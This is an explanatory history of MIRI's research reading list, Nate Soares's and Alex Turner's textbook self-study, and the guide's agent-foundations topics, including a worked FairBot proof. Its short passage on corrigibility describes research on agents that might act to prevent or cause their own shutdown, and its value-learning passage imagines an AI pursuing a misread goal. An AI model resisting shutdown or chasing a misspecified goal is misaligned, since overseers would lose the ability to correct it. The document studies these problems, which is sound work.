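# MIRI's research guide and textbook self-study as a route into agent foundations

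## MIRI's course list and Nate Soares's self-study, 2013–2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that in the mid-2010s worked mainly on mathematical questions about safe artificial intelligence. It published reading lists for people who hoped to join that work. In November 2014 MIRI (2014) announced "A Guide to MIRI's Research" by MIRI researcher Nate Soares, which replaced an earlier course list by Louie Helm. Soares had taught himself from Helm's list the year before, while working as a programmer at Google. In 2018 Alex Turner, a graduate student, began working through the guide in public.

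These lists led to agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making agents. The field aims to clarify what a safe AI would be. In 2013 MIRI's staff more often spoke of Friendly AI (FAI), meaning advanced AI that reliably benefits people. Soares explained the approach through computer chess in the online discussion of his *MIRI research guide* (2014). In 1950 Claude Shannon specified an algorithm that would play perfect chess given enough computing power. No machine could run it, and it took another half century for a practical program to beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon had defined perfect play, and MIRI wanted a similarly exact definition of safety before anyone tried to design a safe system.

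One of MIRI's main research problems in 2013 concerned self-trust. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove and must decide whether to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. It would need some assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. MIRI called agents "tiling agents" if they could get around this obstacle and pass their goals down a line of successors. Working on the problem required a good deal of mathematical logic.

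Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Helm's list and Soares's reviews of the listed books both appeared there. The blog's best-known texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Helm's course list

Helm published the list in January 2013 as *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. He had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but had come to see it as mostly a mathematical one because nobody had yet formalized the theory of self-reference and decision-making it required. He and several MIRI interns chose 22 subjects. For these he recommended courses at four leading universities, online courses where he could find them, and textbooks for people studying alone. He also used the list to recruit, asking anyone who already knew most of the material to write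 to MIRI, which rarely heard from such people.

The 22 subjects began with cognitive science and the psychology of bias, followed by functional programming, discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory, logic and algorithms. Next came numerical analysis, computability, quantum computing, parallel computing, automated program verification, three courses in probability and statistics, machine learning and AI. The list ended with incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. Helm gave a reason for each subject. Some reasons concerned open theoretical problems. For example, he included logic because he expected self-improving AI to run into Gödel's incompleteness results. Others were practical, such as including parallel computing because he thought the first true AIs would probably need every processor available.

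Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, added in the comments that MIRI was looking for great mathematicians, not yet great programmers. The list nevertheless included numerical analysis and parallel computing, which one reply to *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* called out of place in a field still so far from writing any code. Another reader, a computer science graduate who had skipped seven of the recommended courses, thought a cursory knowledge of most of them would be enough. A third complained that the list had no game theory, social choice or mechanism design.

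Soares later explained in the discussion of the *MIRI research guide* that the list was broad because Helm had compiled it before MIRI turned to the technical questions, collecting subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates that turn, from public outreach to mathematical research, to 2013. Soares picked up the list that same year, as MIRI's work was moving away from it.

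### Eighteen weeks of study

Nearly everything known about how Soares studied comes from his own accounts, mainly *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), which he wrote three weeks after his first MIRI workshop.

Soares was 23 or 24 when he began, with bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics and about five years of professional programming experience. At school he had been two years ahead in mathematics and had won regional competitions, but decided against pursuing the subject. His only college courses in the mathematics department were multivariable calculus and real analysis. He had never studied mathematical logic as such, but by his own description he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate." He knew algorithms, data structures and discrete mathematics well, had taught himself the functional programming language Haskell in 2008, and had dabbled in type theory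 and category theory.

Soares read the Sequences about a year before he wrote the account. In August 2013 he started donating to MIRI and studying mathematics, and from 11 August to 12 December he worked through all or part of seven books.

| Book | Where he got the suggestion | How much he read | When he wrote about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heuristics and Biases* | Helm's list | All | By 1 October 2013 |
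| *Cognitive Science* | Helm's list | All | By 1 October 2013 |
| *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | Helm's list | All | By 1 October 2013 |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | Helm's list | All | By 1 October 2013 |
| *Model Theory* | Helm's list | First half | 30 October 2013 |
| *Computability and Logic* | Muehlhauser | All | About November 2013 |
| *The Logic of Provability* | Muehlhauser, it appears | First half | No review |

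Soares put his total study time at slightly under 500 hours. In most weeks he studied 30 to 40 hours over six days. On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three to four hours in the evening, and on a weekend day he studied for 8 to 12 hours on and off. In November, when he also took part in a novel-writing challenge, he studied 5 to 15 hours a week. These figures are estimates, but the weekly rates imply a total of about 420 to 600 hours, which is consistent with his own.

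Soares read each book, did the exercises, and rewrote the hard parts in his own words. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside and came back to it later. If he was still stuck, he restated the problem along with all the relevant material, which at least showed him where he was confused and gave him a specific question to ask on a mathematics Q&A site. He skipped exercises he found tedious when he was sure he knew the material. When he finished a book, he started the next one immediately and drafted a review of the one he had finished, usually on the following Sunday. He found that writing summaries, especially of MIRI's research papers, kept him from glossing over things.

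About ten weeks in, Soares wrote a separate post of advice, most of it prompted by his struggle with *Model Theory*. His main recommendation was to study with a friend, though he admitted that he had not found one. Most of the hours he lost went to trivial mistakes, such as misreading a symbol, that anyone looking over his shoulder could have corrected in seconds. The friend would not need to know more than he did, as long as they made different mistakes. He also learned to reread. Chapters of *Model Theory* made no sense to him at first and took about three passes each, and the second pass helped more than he had expected. When he still could not do the problems, he wrote an explanation of the chapter in a text file, sketching each proof and saying why it mattered, and this often made the problems easy. Even so, he spent only 30 to 50 percent of his planned hours on that book actually studying,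 compared with a usual rate that he guessed was 80 percent. He ended by warning against filling the whole schedule, because of the stress.

He did not follow that last piece of advice closely. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* he reports losing a little weight, twice catching himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and slipping from "exemplary" to "good" at his job. He thought someone could keep up the pace for longer but did not intend to try. He also had help that not every self-taught student has. He lived with two close friends, and the people around him knew what he was doing and made allowances.

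### What he thought of the books

In *Book Review: Cognitive Science* (2013), Soares recommended against the book Helm had put first on the list. He complained of superficial explanations and confused arguments, and estimated that 80 percent of it could be cut without loss. He later judged that neither *Cognitive Science* nor *Heuristics and Biases* had much to do with MIRI's research at the time, though the second had been useful to him. The category theory book suited him better. He said most of the benefit came from its exercises, the first five of which cleared up several misconceptions, and he noted in *Book Review: Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* (2013) that Haskell and type theory had already given him some feel for the subject.

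Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* (1960) is about 100 pages long. Soares liked its brevity and its exercises, and valued the practice with ordinal and cardinal numbers. But in *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory* (2013) he found it dated. Halmos wrote before mathematicians had shown that the standard axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, and he accepted the axiom of choice without discussing weaker versions. Soares's more serious complaint was that Halmos presented axioms as facts, where a modern author would treat them as tools and weigh their benefits and drawbacks. He suggested that MIRI find an equally short modern replacement. He also guessed that logic, model theory and provability would matter more than set theory, which turned out to be true for his own path.

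On 1 October 2013 Soares wrote on LessWrong that a number of people had told him the list as a whole was out of date and lacked the books most relevant to MIRI's current research. He accepted the point and said he would take detours. A commenter asked why he trusted the list at all, since it seemed suited to someone who knew little and he clearly knew more. Soares answered that it was a reasonable starting place but not sacred. He was already skipping to the subjects that looked relevant, treating category theory and set theory as warm-ups for model theory, and collecting suggestions from people close to the research. Muehlhauser had pointed him to texts on provability logic, which studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

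Soares put *Model Theory* down a little less than halfway through, having concluded that he should have read a logic textbook first. He turned to *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos and colleagues, which Muehlhauser had recommended. It starts with the sizes of infinite sets and Turing machines, moves on to first-order logic and incompleteness, and reaches a full proof of Löb's theorem in chapter 18. In *Book Review: Computability and Logic* (2013), Soares praised it warmly and asked MIRI to add it to the course list. He thought chapters 9 to 13 would have made *Model Theory* quite a bit easier. But he wrote that the book had not been very useful to him, because he already knew the computability material and found the logic rather elementary after *Model Theory*. The closing chapter on provability logic, his original reason for picking up the book, felt rushed to him. A year later,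 in the discussion of the *MIRI research guide*, he called *Model Theory* "rather brutal" and said that readers needed only its first two or so chapters to follow MIRI's work on tiling agents.

### From the workshop to a job

In December 2013 MIRI held a workshop on logic, probability and reflection. It invited Soares for the first two days and said he could stay longer if things went well, which they did. He helped Benja Fallenstein, a regular at these workshops, find a result about tiling agents that they named Fallenstein's monster. In early January MIRI made him a research associate. Research associates were unpaid collaborators, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The mechanics of my recent productivity*. He kept his job at Google until he started full time at MIRI on 1 April 2014. He became its executive director on 1 June 2015.

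Soares gives the reading much of the credit, and MIRI (2014) partly supports him. According to its hiring notice, he worked through much of the course list in time for the workshop and showed there that he could contribute in several ways, including writing. He had studied five books from the list, two of which he later judged irrelevant to the research. He had also studied *Computability and Logic*, which was not on the list but covered mathematical logic, computability and incompleteness, three more of Helm's 22 subjects. He already knew several of the others from his degree and from Haskell. In August he lacked formal logic, and the books taught him that. As starting points for others, he recommended only *Naïve Set Theory*, *Computability and Logic* and the first two chapters of *Model Theory*, and only for readers with a background like his. He had also studied and summarized MIRI's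 paper on tiling agents. The workshop result was on that subject, which no textbook on the list covered.

The workshop probably mattered more to the hiring decision than the list did. In *One medical expansion of MIRI* (2014), Muehlhauser announced Soares and Fallenstein as new full-time researchers and introduced both as participants in the 2013 workshops. Fallenstein had attended four of them. MIRI's notice credits her with several new results and does not mention the course list. The timing was also good, because MIRI was growing. Its *2014 in review* reports that it had one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014 and four by the time of writing.

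Personal contact is harder to separate from the study, because the two happened together. Soares says that he "successfully signaled" his competence and drive "to the right people" and that this played a part, but he does not explain how he did it. The public record suggests that his book reviews helped. He posted them on a site that MIRI's staff read, and by the start of October MIRI's executive director was recommending books to him. Someone who had read the same seven books in private would have learned the same logic but might never have been invited.

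Within a year of the workshop, Soares had written or co-written a dozen papers and compiled the guide that replaced Helm's list. He used a narrower test than Helm's, including a subject only if readers needed it to understand the research MIRI was actually doing.

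## What the research guide tells readers to study, and why

Soares wrote the guide for people who wanted to follow MIRI's current papers and perhaps add to them. It began with the basics (set theory, logic and probability), then covered six research topics, each with its own papers and sometimes a textbook. It ended with "other tools", branches of mathematics that are useful but optional. MIRI promised to update the guide regularly as new lines of research opened up. According to *MIRI's technical agenda*, Soares revised it in February 2015 to match the research agenda MIRI had just published.

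### How Soares chose the books

Soares's criterion was narrower than Helm's. In the LessWrong discussion of the guide, he gave it as "prerequisites that are directly necessary to learning and understanding our active technical research." The guide left out Helm's recommendations on functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning, as well as the psychology books at the top of Helm's list and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Computability and Logic*, which Soares had asked MIRI to add the year before, replaced three other textbooks on logic and computability.

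Soares applied the same rule to readers' suggestions. When a commenter proposed Judea Pearl's book on causality, Soares replied that the guide's chapters on probabilistic graphical models already covered most of what readers would need, and that the book could be dense. Another commenter preferred the *Homotopy Type Theory* book, which sets out a new foundation for mathematics. He accepted it as a substitute for the guide's optional book on type theory, but said it had "a bad habit of sending people down the homotopy rabbit hole."

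The table gives the main textbooks in the November 2014 version, with later changes in the last column.

| Subject | Book in November 2014 | Chapters | Soares's reason | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos, *Naïve Set Theory* | All | Most modern mathematics rests on it | None |
| Computation and logic | Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic* | All | Shows what machines can and cannot do | Chapters 1–18 only |
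| Probability theory | Jaynes, *Probability Theory* | 1–4 | Central to rational agency | None |
| Probabilistic inference | Koller and Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* | 3–5 and 9 | Shows how to draw inferences from a model of the world | Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, 1–5 |
| First-order logic (for tiling agents) | Chang and Keisler, *Model Theory* | 1–2 | MIRI's toy models use it | Enderton, *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* |
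| More probability (for logical uncertainty) | Feller, *Introduction to Probability Theory* | 1, 5, 6 and 9 | Supplements Jaynes | None |
| Decision theory | Peterson, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* | All | Surveys the field | None |
| Game theory | Tadelis, *Game Theory* | All | Many open problems involve several agents | None |
| Provability logic | Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* | 1–5, and 6–9 "if enthusiastic" | Expresses what one agent can prove about another | None |
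| Statistics | None | – | Helps with MIRI's later work on machine learning | Wasserman, *All of Statistics* |
| Machine learning | None | – | Gives practical familiarity | Andrew Ng's online course; Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning* |
| Artificial intelligence | None | – | Puts MIRI's theoretical work in context | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* |

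Much of the guide's reading list is what Soares himself read in 2013, without the parts that had not helped him. Three of his seven books became main reading, as did the opening chapters of *Model Theory*, while *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* became optional. Soares had not read everything he recommended, and included the game theory textbook because he had "heard good things" about it. A reader later listed 19 of the guide's books on Goodreads under the title *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. Halmos was still among them, although Soares had once wanted a modern replacement.

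He also wanted readers to learn a result that MIRI's researchers called VNM rationality and used in every topic. He thought Wikipedia was enough for this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey a few consistency axioms, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

The optional subjects are discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, computational complexity and program verification. Soares included them because distant branches of mathematics often turn out to be connected, so someone who knows one very well will probably find a use for it. The textbooks for these subjects on the Goodreads list are by Kenneth Rosen, Sheldon Axler, J. Roger Hindley, Benjamin Pierce, James Munkres, Michael Sipser and Christel Baier. MIRI later replaced Rosen's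 book with one available online.

### The six research topics

In 2014 the topics were corrigibility, naturalized induction, tiling agents, logical uncertainty, value learning and decision theory. They demanded very different amounts of preparation.

MIRI called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Research on corrigibility was so new that Soares thought a paper or two would bring a reader up to date. MIRI was mostly working on one small part of it, which was how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Naturalized induction is the study of how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. Soares could offer only a series of blog posts on this topic.

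Tiling agents, the subject of Soares's own first result, required much more logic. After two chapters of *Model Theory*, readers went through four papers in order. The first covers the Löbian obstacle, which leaves an agent with too little trust in its successors. The second, on the "procrastination paradox", covers the opposite danger, which is that many ways around the obstacle give an agent so much trust in itself that its reasoning becomes unsound. The third describes a probabilistic logic that can reason about itself, but this also turned out to be unsound. The fourth presents a toy model in which sound agents can gain confidence in similar successors.

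Soares knew of no good textbook on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Soares asked readers to imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that sends a ball down one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine works and still not have had time to deduce which chute the ball will take. He recommended studying more probability theory and then reading four papers on assigning probabilities to logical statements.

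Value learning, the problem of how an AI could learn what people want, attracted the most public attention, but MIRI found it less approachable than many of the other problems. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, the version now on MIRI's website, Soares illustrates the difficulty by describing an AI that learns from scenes of happy people, marked good, and sad people, marked bad. It might conclude that people value human-shaped things that smile, and try to build many tiny smiling figures.

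Decision theory had the most textbooks. To choose the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen after each one available, and Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of such hypotheticals existed. He illustrated the problem with a short program containing an agent that can output One, Two or Three. Three leads to the best outcome, but the agent's model of the world is wrong and it outputs Two. Anyone reading the code can see that Three would have been better. Yet the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and will always output Two, so it is unclear what "would have happened" if it had done otherwise. MIRI had made some progress by studying agents that prove things about each other, and readers needed provability logic to follow that work.

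### Using Löb's theorem to get cooperation

The guide assigns the first five chapters of *The Logic of Provability* as preparation for a paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but two versions with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

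Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, although mutual defection seems just as plausible at first, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

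□P means that Peano arithmetic proves P, and → means "if ... then". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P. Here, A is the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B is the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it can prove A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Both facts follow directly from the programs' definitions, so Peano arithmetic proves them.
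2. Combining them gives (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

So a proof exists that each FairBot will cooperate, and both programs find it and cooperate. The result depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. If two programs instead defected only when they could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

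Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, and the guide also recommends his posts on decision theory. Unlike the program that looks for exact copies, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. No real program could search through every possible proof, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks all proofs up to a large enough length also cooperates with itself. Researchers still use the example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the same derivation.

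FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would pass this test, because no proof exists that an always-defecting program will cooperate. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it contains no such proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for any consistent system of this kind. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

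The guide's logic books cover all these ingredients. *Computability and Logic* explains how a formula can refer to itself, as FairBot's definition must. It also proves Löb's theorem, and the later version of the guide tells readers to stop after the chapter containing that proof. *The Logic of Provability* gives the rules for working with □.

### How to use the guide, and how to get hired

In 2014 Soares told readers to start with whichever basics interested them and to move back and forth between those and the research topics. He advised them to skip what they already knew, switch topics if they lost interest, and replace or drop any textbook they disliked. He asked them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away." The later version adds that the guide is not linear, and Soares recommends learning the basics and then studying a single topic in depth.

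Two commenters on LessWrong started with an optional discrete mathematics textbook instead of the essentials. Each was about a quarter of the way through, and one planned to read about set theory next. They agreed to get in touch about a joint study schedule. Soares invited anyone who meant to work through the guide to write to him for guidance and encouragement. But he warned that he had only described the research topics and had not tried to argue that they mattered. MIRI was still writing the papers that would make that argument.

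The 2014 version also described "perhaps the shortest path" to a research job at MIRI. Readers would study the material, go to the nearest MIRIx workshop a few times, and then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show that they could contribute to current research. MIRIx workshops were local events that volunteers ran with MIRI's support. Soares had followed the same path, except for the MIRIx workshops.

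In the later version, Soares gave two routes. One was still to attend a MIRI workshop and get to know the staff, though he warned that places were limited and that there could be long gaps between workshops. The other was to solve an open problem independently and post the result on MIRI's research forum. Reading was only preparation for either route, because applicants had to show MIRI that they could do research.

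### The dispute over AI textbooks

The guide at first included no textbook on AI. One LessWrong reader, who was trying to build a general AI in their spare time, objected strongly. They argued that real AI programs always simplify general theories to make them computable, and that a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. The reader concluded that MIRI's researchers needed to know what programmers could do with real hardware and known algorithms, and that the basics should at least include *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

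The critic then borrowed an argument from the book's early chapters on search. If each step offers b choices and the goal is k steps away, searching forward means examining about b^k possibilities, while searching from both ends until the searches meet takes only about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is about 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. The critic thought MIRI was searching only forward from theory, when it should also have been working backward from designs that someone could build. The critic also thought dangerous AI might be only 5 to 20 years away. Soares's 95 percent interval for general AI ran from 5 to 150 years, with a mean of around 50, but he agreed that MIRI should be on a 20- to 30-year track.

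Soares answered with his analogy to computer chess. Shannon needed to understand computation to define perfect play, but he did not need the game-playing heuristics of 1950. Soares said MIRI was at a similar stage, and it was too early to look for practical designs. He agreed that knowing about modern AI was useful, but said nobody needed it to understand MIRI's current research.

Shannon's work does not fit this account perfectly. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) covers both the ideal and a usable approximation, a formula for estimating how good a position is partway through a game. This is close to what the critic was recommending.

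Kaj Sotala, another commenter, had some sympathy with both sides. He pointed out that Shannon had at least known the basic facts of chess, such as that two players take turns moving pieces. If Shannon had looked for a way to win any game, including football and tag, he would probably not have found anything useful. Sotala also imagined MIRI building its theory on VNM rationality while researchers in practical AI discovered that it was the wrong framework. If MIRI's staff did not hear of the discovery, they would waste their time. Elsewhere in the discussion, Soares put the chance that VNM rationality would prove inadequate at about 15 percent.

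Soares agreed that researchers needed some grounding, but thought that logic and the foundations of computer science provided it. He compared knowledge of modern AI to knowledge of assembly languages, which Shannon could do without, rather than to knowledge of chess. He added that MIRI had only three full-time researchers and could not try every approach at once. His reply is a good account of what someone must know to read MIRI's papers, since the FairBot proof, for example, uses no AI. The reply is a weaker answer to Sotala, who was asking how MIRI would find out if its papers addressed the wrong problem.

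Soares said he might add the textbook to the optional tools, and a commenter later reported that it was back, near the bottom of the guide. MIRI eventually moved AI up to the basics. It also added statistics there to prepare readers for the machine learning agenda it adopted in 2016.

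## Alex Turner's study of the guide from 2018

Alex Turner began studying the revised guide in early 2018, during the second year of a computer science PhD in a lab that worked on molecules. He had just become convinced that someone needed to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI do what people want. Soares had written the guide partly for students who wondered what to study if they wanted to join MIRI, and Turner roughly fit that description.

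By his own account, Turner remembered little formal mathematics. He had been the outstanding mathematics student in his high school class and had taken a proof-based linear algebra course in college, but he had skimmed the mathematics in the rest of his computer science degree. In a deep learning class he struggled to remember what an eigenvalue was, and he had forgotten how to integrate by parts. Nearly everything known about how he studied comes from his own posts. He wrote most of them soon after finishing each book, so they rely less on memory than a later account would.

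### What he read

Turner, posting on LessWrong as TurnTrout, wrote about his reading in *Becoming Stronger*, a series of 22 posts that he introduced as "my journey through the MIRI research guide." Fifteen of them are about books. The dates below are approximate because LessWrong's list gives only each post's age in years.

| Book | Date of post | In the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Halmos, *Naïve Set Theory* | Early 2018 | Yes |
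| Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | Spring 2018 | Yes |
| Axler, *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Spring 2018 | Yes, optional |
| Wasserman, *All of Statistics* | Spring 2018 | Yes |
| Tao, *Analysis I* | Spring 2018 | No |
| Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning* | Summer 2018 | No |
| Tao, *Analysis II* | Late summer 2018 | No |
| Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic* | Early 2019 | Yes |
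| *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | 2019 | No |
| Munkres, *Topology* | 2020 | Yes, optional |
| *A First Course in Ordinary Differential Equations* | 2020 | No |
| *A Friendly Approach to Functional Analysis* | 2020 | No |
| Euclid, *Elements* | 2020 | No |
| *Modern Principles of Economics* | 2021 | No |
| *The Manga Guide to Physiology* | 2024 or 2025 | No |

Only six of the fifteen books come from the guide. By early 2019 Turner had also finished *Understanding Machine Learning* and the first five chapters of Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, both of which the guide recommends, and had read much of two books on computational complexity. So he had covered most of the guide's basics, but the series has no post on the guide's textbooks on decision theory, game theory or provability logic, which lead into MIRI's research topics.

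Many of his additions were in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. In spring 2018 he thought MIRI's mathematics was mostly discrete and suspected that analysis was a luxury he might not have time for. But the calculus exercises in his other books made him uncomfortable, and within a couple of months he published a post on the first volume of Terence Tao's analysis textbook.

In the first half of 2018, Turner finished about one book a month. A wrist injury interrupted that pace, and some of the later books were slow to read anyway. In *Continuous Improvement* (2020), he reports reading 349 pages of *Topology* at about half an hour a page, or roughly 175 hours in total.

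### Learning to write proofs without a teacher

Turner finished *Naïve Set Theory* in just over a week while taking a heavy course load. In *Set Up for Success* (2018), he says he had to concentrate hard on every new concept at first, but came to read the notation almost as fluently as the English around it. His programming background sometimes got in the way. In set theory, a function is a fixed set of input-output pairs, and Turner lost time trying to work out how a function could look up its outputs, as a program would.

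Turner had the most trouble with the proof of Zorn's lemma. The lemma applies to a collection in which some members rank above others, though many pairs may be unranked. A chain is a group of members in which every pair is ranked. If, for every chain, the collection contains a member that ranks at least as high as everything in the chain, then the collection has at least one member that nothing outranks. Mathematicians often use the lemma to prove that something exists when they have no way to construct it.

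Turner understood what the lemma meant, but he stared at its proof for three hours without following it, despite reading other versions. He worked it out on the bus home from his classes. He then rewrote the proof in his own notation and posted it, complaining that Halmos's version made readers keep track of too many variables.

Because he had no mathematics degree, Turner also tried to check his own standards. Whenever Halmos began a proof, Turner sketched one in his head before reading on. Sometimes he expected a short, easy proof but found that his sketch was not rigorous enough. He worried that without teachers he might believe he had mastered the guide, go to a MIRIx workshop, and discover that he had set his standards too low.

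The replies were mostly reassuring. One reader thought he would get used to the right level of rigor by reading more textbooks. Another argued that people rarely stay confident and wrong about mathematics, because exercises give instant feedback. This second reader recommended Velleman's *How to Prove It*, which spends about 60 pages on logic that Halmos covers in two, and gave an example of shorthand that confuses beginners: to prove that a set is "the smallest set" with some property, you prove that it is a subset of every set with that property. This explanation contained the kind of mistake Turner was worried about. A third reader pointed out that the set must also have the property itself, since otherwise the empty set would always qualify, being a subset of every set.

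Posting in public gave Turner some of the correction a teacher would have given him. In set theory, a family is a choice of one member from each of several sets, such as "cat" from {cat, dog} and "fire" from {tent, fire}. Turner first described it incorrectly, and a mathematician in the comments explained the mistake. Turner rewrote the passage more than once, avoiding the mathematician's wording to test his own understanding.

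A reader of his post on *Computability and Logic* noticed a more serious mistake. Turner had used "enumerable" to mean "computable", and the difference between the two is central to the book. The set of programs that eventually halt is enumerable, because a computer can run every program in parallel and list each one when it stops. But the set is not computable, because no program can decide for every program whether it will halt.

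Soares had advised people to study with a friend but never found a study partner himself. Two readers of Turner's first post offered to study with him or help him, and a mathematics graduate student sometimes answered his questions on Discord.

### Exercises, hints and rereading

Turner did far more exercises than most people who read a textbook alone. *Linear Algebra Done Right* has 561, and he did nearly all of those in the first seven chapters and a random 15 percent in the last three. When he was stuck for 10 to 20 minutes, he looked for a hint and then tried to work out what should have led him to the idea. He needed fewer hints as he went on, though the problems got harder. A set of about 20 exercises took him three hours at most, but he already knew the material in the first three chapters from college.

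In *Turning Up the Heat* (2018), he reports doing every exercise in *Analysis II*, but he tells readers to skip one because it is wrong. The exercise involves a "strict contraction", a function that always brings points closer together, whose slope is nevertheless 1 somewhere. A commenter proposed f(x) = x/(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1. For two different points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| = |x − y| / ((1 + x)(1 + y)),

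which is smaller than |x − y|. The slope is 1/(1 + x)², which equals 1 at x = 0, so the function seems to work.

Turner replied that Tao's definition was stricter, because it required a fixed number c, less than 1, such that the function shrinks every distance to at most c times its original size. The slope can then never exceed c, so no such function exists. He credited this proof to TheMajor, a LessWrong user who had often helped him. The commenter found that Tao had since relaxed the definition in his list of corrections, and Turner agreed that the exercise now had a solution.

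Turner took longer to understand *Computability and Logic*. An operation called minimization confused him for days. It takes a function and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number for which the function returns 0. If there is no such number, the search never ends. He could not see how an operation could count as computable if it sometimes gave no answer.

Turner understood why minimization is computable when he came back to the book several months later. He imagined having to name a number larger than x when he could use x only to check his guesses. A search with a limit fixed in advance would fail if x was large enough, but counting upward one step at a time would succeed for every finite x. The count would go on forever only if x were infinite, and then there would be no answer to find. Minimization is computable in the same sense, because it gives a definite procedure that finds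 an answer whenever one exists.

When he returned, Turner was frustrated by how much of the notation he seemed to have forgotten. But when he reread several chapters, he found them so easy that he was bored, and he decided he had forgotten only the details. He did all the exercises in the first 19 chapters and skipped the last eight, which he found dull. He thought provability logic was probably the most important topic he had skipped, and he planned to study it separately.

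### The move into AI safety

Turner entered AI safety research before he had done most of this reading. In January 2018 he saw an advertisement for a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. In *Swimming Upstream* (2018), Turner recalls doubting that he could compete, since he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He applied anyway, mainly to learn what he should work on.

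Turner opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 29-page survey of research questions, and chose the problem that interested him most. After about 20 minutes of thought, he had an idea. He suspected it was either flawed or already known, so he wrote code to test it, and the results supported it. CHAI accepted him. He came up with the idea within weeks of taking the problem seriously, so the textbooks cannot have contributed much to it.

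To accept the internship, Turner had to leave a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer. His advisor disagreed with him about the importance of safety work for more advanced AI. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, had asked Turner why he was still working on molecules, a question he had been avoiding. He consulted the center's staff, confidential services at his university and AI safety researchers around the world. He also imagined regretting the move a year later and asked himself what might have gone wrong. He decided to change research areas and found a new advisor. His old advisor argued against the decision but respected it.

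Turner planned to work with the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell on two projects that summer. One was to extend Inverse Reward Design, a method that uses the reward designers wrote down to work out what they wanted. The other was Whitelist Learning, the idea in Turner's proposal.

### Research on impact and power

Turner's first major result was about side effects. It is hard to tell an AI exactly what a clean room should look like, but it may be easier to penalize actions that are obviously a big deal, such as making a mess. Earlier researchers had measured an action's impact by how much it changed the world. Turner thought impact depended on how much the action changed an agent's ability to get what it wanted. For example, a bomb that explodes in an empty desert changes the world but leaves nobody worse off.

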